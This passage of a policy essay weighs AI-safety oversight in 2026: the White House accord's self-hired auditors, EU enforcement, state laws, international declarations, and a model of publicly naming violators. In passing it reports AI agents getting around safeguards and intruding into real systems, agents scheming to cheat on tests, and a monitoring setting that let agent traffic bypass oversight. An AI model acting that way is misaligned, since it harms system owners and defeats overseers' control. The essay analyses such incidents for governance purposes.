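These commitments are better than most of the 11 actions in the G7 code, because somebody can check on 1 January whether a roadmap exists. But they mostly concern whether a company has set up an audit process, and a company could meet every deadline with an inexperienced auditor and very low standards. Stan also notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. Varnholt could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years, and still have met the deadline.

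### Who chooses the auditor, and who reads the report

Each company hires its own auditor. The published commitments give the government no role in approving the choice and provide no public money, so the company presumably pays. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have the same problem with their financial auditors, whom they also pay, but the law does a lot to limit it. The company must publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts, and the auditor applies accounting and auditing standards that the company did not write. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress also created a board to inspect the audit firms. The accord takes the independent board committee from this system but omits most of the rest.

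Patrick Sullivan, who works for the audit firm A-LIGN, wants rules for the auditors too. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Sullivan's firm has a commercial interest in this, but the risk he describes is real. If one firm asks for four months and access to training records, and another will sign off after two weeks of interviews, a developer in a hurry can hire the second.

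The companies also write their own minimum standards and are supposed to agree on best practices at their regular meetings. The standards are due a month after the companies hire the auditors, so an auditor may start work before there is anything to audit against. Six different internal standards would also make the results hard to compare, since a company with strict standards might fail its audit while a competitor with looser ones passed.

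Even a strict auditor would assess a company's controls rather than the safety of its models. The American chemical industry tried something similar when it required members of Responsible Care to have their management systems certified, and researchers found no discernible effect on average emissions or accidents. The White House accord is somewhat stronger as written, because its auditors are supposed to determine whether the controls work. A good auditor might test them by trying to get a model past them, but an auditor could also read the wording narrowly and check only that the company followed its own procedures.

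The findings go to the board committee. In Mascellino's account, the companies do not promise to publish them, send them to the government or show them to one another. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, also keeps its reports confidential, but it chooses its own inspectors, and the chief executives must all be present when its head reads out the scores. A developer's directors would see only their own company's findings, and they may have approved the strategy that caused the problem.

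Suppose Varnholt's auditor finds that the company's monitoring misses a quarter of a model's attempts to reach the internet during tests. The committee reads the report and tells management to fix the problem, but management postpones the work until after the next release. The committee could insist, or the auditor could resign. If neither happens, nothing in the accord would make the failure public, and Varnholt could keep calling itself independently audited.

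The public might still find out. An employee could go to the press, as people at OpenAI seem to have done, or a victim could report an intrusion. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are also publicly traded, and securities law may require a listed company to disclose a failure serious enough to matter to investors. Anthropic was preparing to go public too. Its leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Investors can learn very little from such a general warning about whether a particular control failed an audit.

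Company-funded review can be public. Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and publishes its rulings, including those that go against Meta. Two days after the signing, the board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board's record is limited to content moderation, where outsiders can usually see the post in dispute, but it shows that a company can agree in advance to let a body it funds criticise it in public.

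### Supporters and critics

The accord's supporters mostly value that the companies accepted it without a new law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), which called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued at the White House that safety does not conflict with innovation, because it is how companies earn trust.

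Trump gave a more practical reason for leaving the work to developers, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone else to examine the models because they are so complex. Few people outside the developers have the necessary skills. But the accord also depends on outsiders being able to assess the companies' controls, so if Trump is right, the external audits will be weak as well.

A better argument for the accord is that the alternative in 2026 was probably no federal measure. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. State legislatures were passing laws, but mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots. The companies could also hire auditors within three months, whereas Congress would have needed much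 longer to pass a law and set up an agency.

Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, were more cautious than Sacks and described the agreement as "a start". If the companies later add a common standard and publish the results, the first round of private audits may prove to be useful practice. If they add nothing, the accord could make matters worse by giving Congress a reason to wait. Responsible Care shows that an industry can run a code for more than a decade before bringing in outside auditors, and then choose a rather undemanding audit.

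Critics focused on enforcement. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) said the pact left policing to the AI companies while calls for regulation were growing even inside the industry. Alex Pascal, head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he thinks drives developers to make unsafe decisions. His objection goes beyond the choice of auditor, because a developer that fears losing its lead may ignore even an excellent audit. Neither a committee of its own directors nor a moral obligation to the president removes that fear.

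### The independence of the federal testing centre

Government testers could make up for some of these weaknesses because they don't depend on developers for fees. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If its staff tested a model and found dangers that a company's auditor had missed, officials would have good reason to question the audit.

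But CAISSI's independence is in doubt. In November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The White House has a large stake in American dominance in AI and in the success of companies' self-policing, so its officials have reasons to dislike a test result that embarrasses a leading developer. They could delay the result or keep it confidential in the name of national security.

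Any president would want to hear quickly about a model that could attack a power grid, and informal reporting is not evidence that anyone has suppressed a result. But outsiders can't tell an urgent briefing from political interference when they see neither the test nor the framework that governs it. CAISSI would be more credible if it published its procedures and had a fixed rule for when to release its findings, so that the White House didn't have to approve each one.

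### How a broken promise could become a public accusation

An accord without penalties can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken voluntary promise to customers as deception. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

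Suppose Varnholt signs the accord and tells customers in January that an independent auditor has verified its safety controls, but the auditor has only signed a contract. The FTC could demand the contract, emails and any draft reports, and question executives. If a majority of the commissioners had reason to believe that Varnholt had broken the law, they could issue a public complaint naming the company. Varnholt could fight the complaint or settle. Companies usually settle without admitting the allegations. The public then gets a detailed accusation and a legally binding order, but no final ruling on who was right. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the order.

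Facebook's case shows both the strength of this route and the weakness of company-hired auditors. A 2012 FTC order, which settled an earlier deception case, required Facebook to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The firm it hired, PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that the privacy controls worked effectively over the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2018 the press exposed the affair, which the auditor's report had not revealed. The FTC then investigated, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

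The FTC was already investigating AI companies when they signed the accord. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed the two companies in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

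The inquiry predates the accord, so these demands are not an attempt to enforce it. They could, however, lead the FTC to compare the companies' public statements about safety with their records, which is the outside check that the G7 never created. Many investigations end without a case, as the record of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority shows, and Anthropic and OpenAI may not have deceived anyone.

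Some parts of the accord would also give the FTC a much stronger case than others. A false claim to have hired an auditor is a misstatement of fact, but a company that missed its January board meeting could reply that it had only aimed to hold one. Lawyers would also argue about the audience, because the companies made their promises to the president rather than to customers. The FTC's case would be stronger if a company had repeated the promise in its advertising or a sales document for business clients.

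The FTC may also be reluctant to bring such a case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the deadlines, so he will know what the companies promised. But a complaint about a broken commitment would mean admitting that an agreement the administration had celebrated, and that he had helped put into effect, was not working.

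Ferguson doesn't seem inclined to take the companies at their word, though. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. The FTC enforces competition law as well as consumer protection law, so competitors who meet regularly to agree on standards, as the accord requires, have to be careful about what else they agree on.

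Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for him, and OpenAI faces a class action in a California court over the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a state law against computer fraud, so they don't have to show that OpenAI broke a voluntary promise.

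## Governments that sought outside checks, 2025 to 2026

Under the White House accord, six companies hire their own auditors and keep the results. European Union officials can demand a developer's records, test its models and fine it. California and New York have passed narrower laws. Three international texts on frontier AI safety also appeared between September and December 2026, but only the European and state laws give anyone the power to establish that a company failed to comply.

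### The EU code of practice

The EU couldn't get compliance checks into the G7 code in 2023, but it didn't need American agreement to regulate its own market. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that launch general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

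These duties are broad, so independent experts drew up a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. A company therefore gains much less by leaving this code than Twitter did by leaving the disinformation code in 2023.

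The safety chapter is far more precise than the G7 code. For each new model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the tests, the remaining risks and the safeguards. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Incident reports have fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. An official with the company's records could check most of this. The public sees less, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps assess or reduce systemic risk.

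On 1 August 2025, the Commission published a list of about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was among them. Meta had refused to sign two weeks earlier. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

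Publishing the list exposed Meta to the "soft shaming" that Yadin describes. The Commission also gave companies a practical reason to sign by saying it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, while other companies could expect more requests for information. Meta still did not sign that summer, perhaps because it judged that answering extra questions would be less of a burden than accepting the code's commitments.

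### What the Commission can do and publish

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office had promised that during the first year it would work informally with signatories and would not treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment.

Suppose Varnholt, the invented developer, signs the safety chapter and then releases a model in March 2027 without any outside evaluation. The AI Office can demand documents from the company. If those don't settle the matter, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts. They can also require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order Varnholt to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before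 imposing a fine, it must give Varnholt its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

This provides the outside check, the finding and the right of reply that the G7 code lacks. But the fine would be for breaking the Act, not the code. Varnholt could admit that it ignored the code's rule on outside evaluators and argue that its own tests met the legal duty just as well. The Commission can monitor whether signatories keep their commitments and consider those commitments when it sets a fine. Even so, a company could break the code without the Commission finding that it broke the law.

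Publication is less certain because the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions against model developers. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does require the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions and name the companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission must inform a board of national representatives about fines and protect trade secrets, but nothing stops it from announcing a decision and naming the company, as it routinely does in competition cases.

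By early December 2026 the Commission seems not to have published any finding against a developer under these powers. It had held them for only four months, and a contested case would normally take much longer, so the lack of findings is weak evidence of how willing it is to use them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns part of the Seoul commitments into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They still choose most of its content, as they did under the voluntary commitments, but breaking their own framework is now illegal. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, was originally stricter, but the state amended it to follow California's law more closely.

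| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same companies |
| Public disclosure | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to an authority if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
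| Official reporting to the public | A yearly summary of incidents without company names | A yearly report from the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Neither state requires an independent audit. In California, a large developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can lawfully answer that it used none. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and defines incidents narrowly. Most categories require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to occur, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The intrusions of summer 2026 may not have met that definition.

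A company's name would become public if the attorney general sued it, since lawsuits are normally public. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. Such a case would be easier for the attorney general than for the Federal Trade Commission, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement affected what customers bought.

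The Midas Project tried to prompt such a case in February 2026, when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as High. The campaigners argued that OpenAI's own framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute shows that a company that drafts its own rules can also explain afterwards what it meant by them, and an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the explanation was wrong.

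SB 53 also requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This wouldn't have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from weakening their pledges to pause, but it makes such changes difficult to hide.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration found too burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress was still deadlocked over AI in September 2026. The administration thus objects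 to American states overseeing American developers, though less strongly than it objects to foreign oversight.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on AI, Finland and Norway launched a short appeal for stronger international control. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders. A press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 20 countries and the European Commission's president. By the next day, the number of countries was 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

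More than half of the original countries were European, among them Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Denmark. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also joined. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members on the launch list. The United States, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and China were not on it, though the text stayed open for other leaders to endorse. No companies signed the text.

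The leaders made three requests, each to a different audience:

- They asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should get "sufficient access to assess risks".
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents".
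- They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

The first request is the firmest. Access matters because an evaluator who can only query a finished product will miss much of what internal records would reveal. But the leaders didn't say who would make testing mandatory, and they addressed the request to companies, so a developer could claim to meet it by requiring testing in its own policy.

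The third request comes closest to what the EU wanted in 2023, an international body with some role in checking. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a company or publishing a manual for national agencies. The leaders asked governments only to explore the idea, and did not provide for publishing evaluators' findings or naming a company that refused to be tested.

### The Paris Call

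Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced a longer text, which the French presidency (Élysée) published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Sources disagree on who signed the declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better evidence because it comes from a government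 that signed. The difference matters because a body can't monitor the signatories without an agreed list of them.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta were also absent, and neither list includes Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. Germany had joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal but is on neither list for Paris.

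The signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities had set or recognised, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". How much this requires depends on the country. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and the September accord lets companies in the United States write their own minimum standards.

The developers' own commitments are weaker. They promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this was appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models for a few days could read this as permission to continue as before. The developers accepted one fairly firm duty, which is to be able to shut down any model operations they control, including during training.

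The Paris Call goes further than the Finnish and Norwegian text on publishing results. The signatories agreed to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. If they do this, readers could compare test results across companies, which the OECD's questionnaires have never allowed. But the findings would cover how models behave, such as how often one helped with a cyberattack, rather than whether a company had kept its promises. The signatories also didn't define "non-sensitive", and a company with an embarrassing result would have an incentive to define it narrowly.

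The governments named verification among the areas that urgently needed results, but created no body to do it. For incidents, they went only as far as exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who might reveal a broken commitment, but the text has no procedure for telling the public if that happens. It also doesn't provide for naming a company that fails to keep its commitments.

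Macron claimed more than the declaration's wording supports. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, he said he had obtained commitments from everyone to better evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, independently and publicly. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest principles came from the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The foundation then drafted ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December. The participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, as well as from government, universities and charities, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries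 House Principles on AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether any of the companies signed. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse), citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites a report in which royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support". The foundation's announcement doesn't call anyone a signatory, and the OpenAI statement it includes says only that the company welcomes the principles. No government appears to have formally accepted the principles, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch reception.

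The absentees are equally hard to identify. The foundation didn't name Meta or xAI, but either could be among the "other major technology companies" it mentioned.

The ten headings listed in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) do not mention independent evaluation, verification or the publication of findings. The closest are that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that power "should not be unaccountable". The foundation says its aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Instead, companies and governments can judge their own choices against the principles (Constantin, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). There is no provision for naming a company that ignores them.

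Some of the detail beneath the headings is more concrete. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or liberty. A journalist could check whether a hospital's AI system offers such an appeal. But if it didn't, the hospital might be at fault rather than the developer, and a developer that never signed could deny having promised anything.

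Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers had to put the principles into practice by testing, verifying and monitoring systems as they change, but didn't say who should do the verifying.

The texts are weaker where companies were more involved. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which no company signed, has the clearest demand for outside access. The Paris text, which companies signed, has several qualifications in the equivalent passage. Companies helped draft the Dumfries House text, and its headings do not include outside evaluation. Three texts with different purposes are not enough to prove that companies caused this, but the pattern is what one would expect if their support had to be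 bargained for.

### Why these governments want checks

The main reason given in the September appeal was that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the appeal two days before he disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government database. A country in Australia's position bears the damage, but the records that would explain it belong to a foreign company.

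Most of the signatories host no frontier developer, so they have little influence over one through tax, public contracts or the threat of a domestic investigation. An international check would give them information that the American government can already request from companies directly. It would also cost them little, because most of the revenue lost if an evaluation delayed a release would be American. Their concern may still be sincere, but governments find it easier to support strict inspections when the inspected companies employ few of their voters.

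Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). At the meeting where Norway announced this, the region's ministers also adopted a statement on relying too heavily on a few providers for critical digital services. A government that can't easily switch suppliers has more reason to inspect the one it has. But the ministers could also build or buy alternatives, and their statement is not itself a request for audits.

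Some of the poorer signatories may care more about access to expertise. The September text says that countries in every region should have access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation", and that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in who benefits from AI. Kenya could not easily assemble a team to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. A shared institution could run the tests and give Kenya the results, whether or not anyone published a list of offenders.

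EU members have a further reason to want outside checks, because they already regulate AI. The EU's AI Office must judge whether developers' tests are adequate. Common international methods would make that easier and weaken the companies' complaint that only Europe makes such demands. Britain has no comparable law, but it has a respected testing institute and some influence as a host for negotiations. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski, of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, who told the Associated Press that Britain was not leading the world in AI as the United States and China were, "but we are a voice".

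### Where they disagree

These governments do not form a bloc against Washington. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September appeal and the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. Japan and the United Kingdom also signed the American declaration, six days after the Dutch government recorded them as signatories in Paris. A government that buys American chips and depends on American security guarantees may prefer to ask for checks in general terms and let others name American companies.

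They also disagree about who should check developers. The EU has given the job to its own officials and backed them with fines. The September signatories want UN members to consider a new international institution, while the Paris signatories put national authorities in charge and rely on existing networks to share methods. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, so the two approaches can coexist. But a developer facing both would want to know whose standard it will be judged by.

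Hosting an AI developer complicates a government's position further. France has Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Call but has neither published the safety framework it promised at Seoul nor reported to the OECD. If an international monitor named companies for failing to publish or report, Mistral could be among the first. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and the British government stayed out of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

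Burnham wants to move faster than the others. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and he hopes to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at a summit in Manchester that November. According to Thesis9, he has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. But the G20 works by consensus, so he would need the agreement of China, Russia and the United States, which spent its own presidency arguing against new oversight bodies.

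## The case for and against naming, tested on the evidence

Even if governments agreed to publicly name developers that break the G7 code, each developer would still decide whether keeping its promises was worth the money. A simple model shows when the threat of publicity would persuade a developer to keep them, and when it would only discourage the developer from signing.

### When a company would comply

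Suppose a company has signed a code. Keeping a commitment costs it c, and a published finding that it broke the commitment costs it L in lost customers, staff and investment. An assessor names a violator with probability p. Assessors also make mistakes, so a company that complies still has a probability f of being wrongly named. Its expected costs are:

- if it complies: c + fL
- if it violates: pL

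The developer therefore complies if c is less than (p − f)L. If an assessor names compliers as often as violators, p − f is zero, and the threat of being named gives developers no reason to comply, however much reputation they would lose.

The following figures are invented. Let c = 20, L = 100 and f = 0.1.

| Chance of naming a violator | Cost of complying | Cost of violating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
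| p = 0.5 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 50 | Comply |
| p = 0.25 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 25 | Violate |

The assessor could fix the second case by catching more violators or by making fewer mistakes. If f fell to 0.02 while p stayed at 0.25, complying would cost 22 and violating 25, so the company would comply.

Mistakes also make a published name less believable. Suppose 15 of 20 signatories comply and five don't. If the assessor names each violator with probability p = 0.5 and each complier with probability f = 0.1, it would name 2.5 violators and 1.5 compliers on average, so three in eight of the named companies would have complied. Once readers noticed, L would probably fall for everyone.

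A company joins only if membership is worth more to it than the cheaper of the two options costs. Suppose membership is worth 27 to Varnholt, the invented developer. If p = 0.25, Varnholt joins and breaks the commitment, because that costs 25. If p = 0.5, the cheaper option costs 30, so Varnholt stays out. The stricter code therefore loses a member that would have broken the commitment under the weaker code.

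Naming non-signatories changes this calculation. Suppose each developer on a published list of those that refused to sign loses 10. Varnholt would lose only 3 by joining the stricter code, so it would join and comply. Under the weaker code, the same list would do harm, because a company that valued membership at 20 would now join too and then break its commitment. Governments should therefore improve the checks before they press companies to sign.

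The model leaves out managers who keep promises because they believe in them and those who break them through carelessness. It also omits the possibility that a company reduces c by rewriting the promise, as four developers did with their pledges to pause. Nobody has measured L for a frontier developer, which matters a lot because with these figures L has to exceed 50 if p = 0.5, and 133 if p = 0.25.

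### What naming could achieve

Supporters argue that naming rewards honest companies. A developer that pays for months of outside testing gains little if a careless competitor can make the same claim unchallenged. One reply is that a certificate would reward careful companies without humiliating anyone, but certificates lose their value if companies can choose who awards them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Responsible Care's certificates also had no discernible effect on emissions. A body that publishes both good and bad findings could do more for honest companies. The contact points that judged companies under the OECD Guidelines cleared more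 of them than they found in breach.

Naming could also inform buyers and legislators. Kalkar and colleagues note that businesses building on a frontier model rarely get enough information from its developer to test it properly for their own purposes. Legislators already use what becomes public. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and scheming to cheat on tests, and calls them a warning shot.

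Sceptics reply that people often learn of a problem and nothing happens. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

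Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the share they ignored may be lower than 86%. Most of the findings were also about model behavior, and a developer might react more strongly to being accused of breaking a commitment. Still, the study gives reason to doubt a scheme that publishes findings without checking what companies do next.

Another argument for naming is that it needs no treaty. The European Commission published each platform's removal rates under the hate speech code without one. But getting the information is harder than publishing it, because an assessor needs either a company's consent or a law to see its records.

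Some developers have consented to outside assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a setting that let an agent's traffic bypass the monitoring entirely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also supplied non-public information for a separate METR report on frontier risks, and did not require METR to get their approval before publishing.

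Relying on companies' consent has limits, however. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, they could not query the model involved. A company that has volunteered once can also decline the next time.

### Whether an assessor could reach a fair finding

Critics can fairly say that the G7's principles are too vague to enforce. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* suggested standard formats for transparency reports and incident reports, but vague wording is only part of the difficulty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and a one-time certificate doesn't work for a system that keeps changing.

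The best reply is to begin with the few duties that assessors can already check without a science of AI safety, such as publishing a report on time. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating criteria that evaluators can verify now from those that still lack a reliable method, and adding more as the methods improve. But companies would then have more reason to work on the measurable duties than on the important ones, a risk familiar from the surgeons' report cards.

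Some of the best evidence would have to stay secret. A report that explained how a model helped design a weapon would itself be dangerous, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects evaluators to produce findings that are national security assets. Readers would have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator keep editorial control and disclose whether anything removed was material to the report's conclusions. A second assessor with access to the full record could also review a disputed finding.

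The United States has gone further toward secrecy by not publishing the framework for its own reviews of models. Campaigners argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed full access to it to write rules for frontier AI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy too. Secret evidence is easier to defend than secret rules, because a company can't prepare its reply without knowing what standard it has to meet.

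Companies worry most about false accusations when officials publish a suspicion, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wanted to do. The obvious remedy is to wait for a finding. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, to keep its investigations and disciplinary proceedings confidential until they are settled or otherwise final, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

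Waiting has a drawback, because customers keep using the product in the meantime. A right of reply also gives guilty companies a chance to argue their way out of being named, which lowers p along with f. The right of reply still strengthens the incentive to comply if f falls by more than p.

Companies might also become less candid about incidents. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once the company has shared them.

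A government could reduce this problem by keeping incident reports confidential, as California does, and naming only companies that fail to file them. Experience with INPO suggests that nuclear operators tolerate very intrusive inspections if the results stay private. But OSHA's press releases prompted more tips from whistleblowers. Publicity may likewise encourage employees of an AI company to report problems, though it may also make managers disclose less, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

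### Whether the companies would stay, and care

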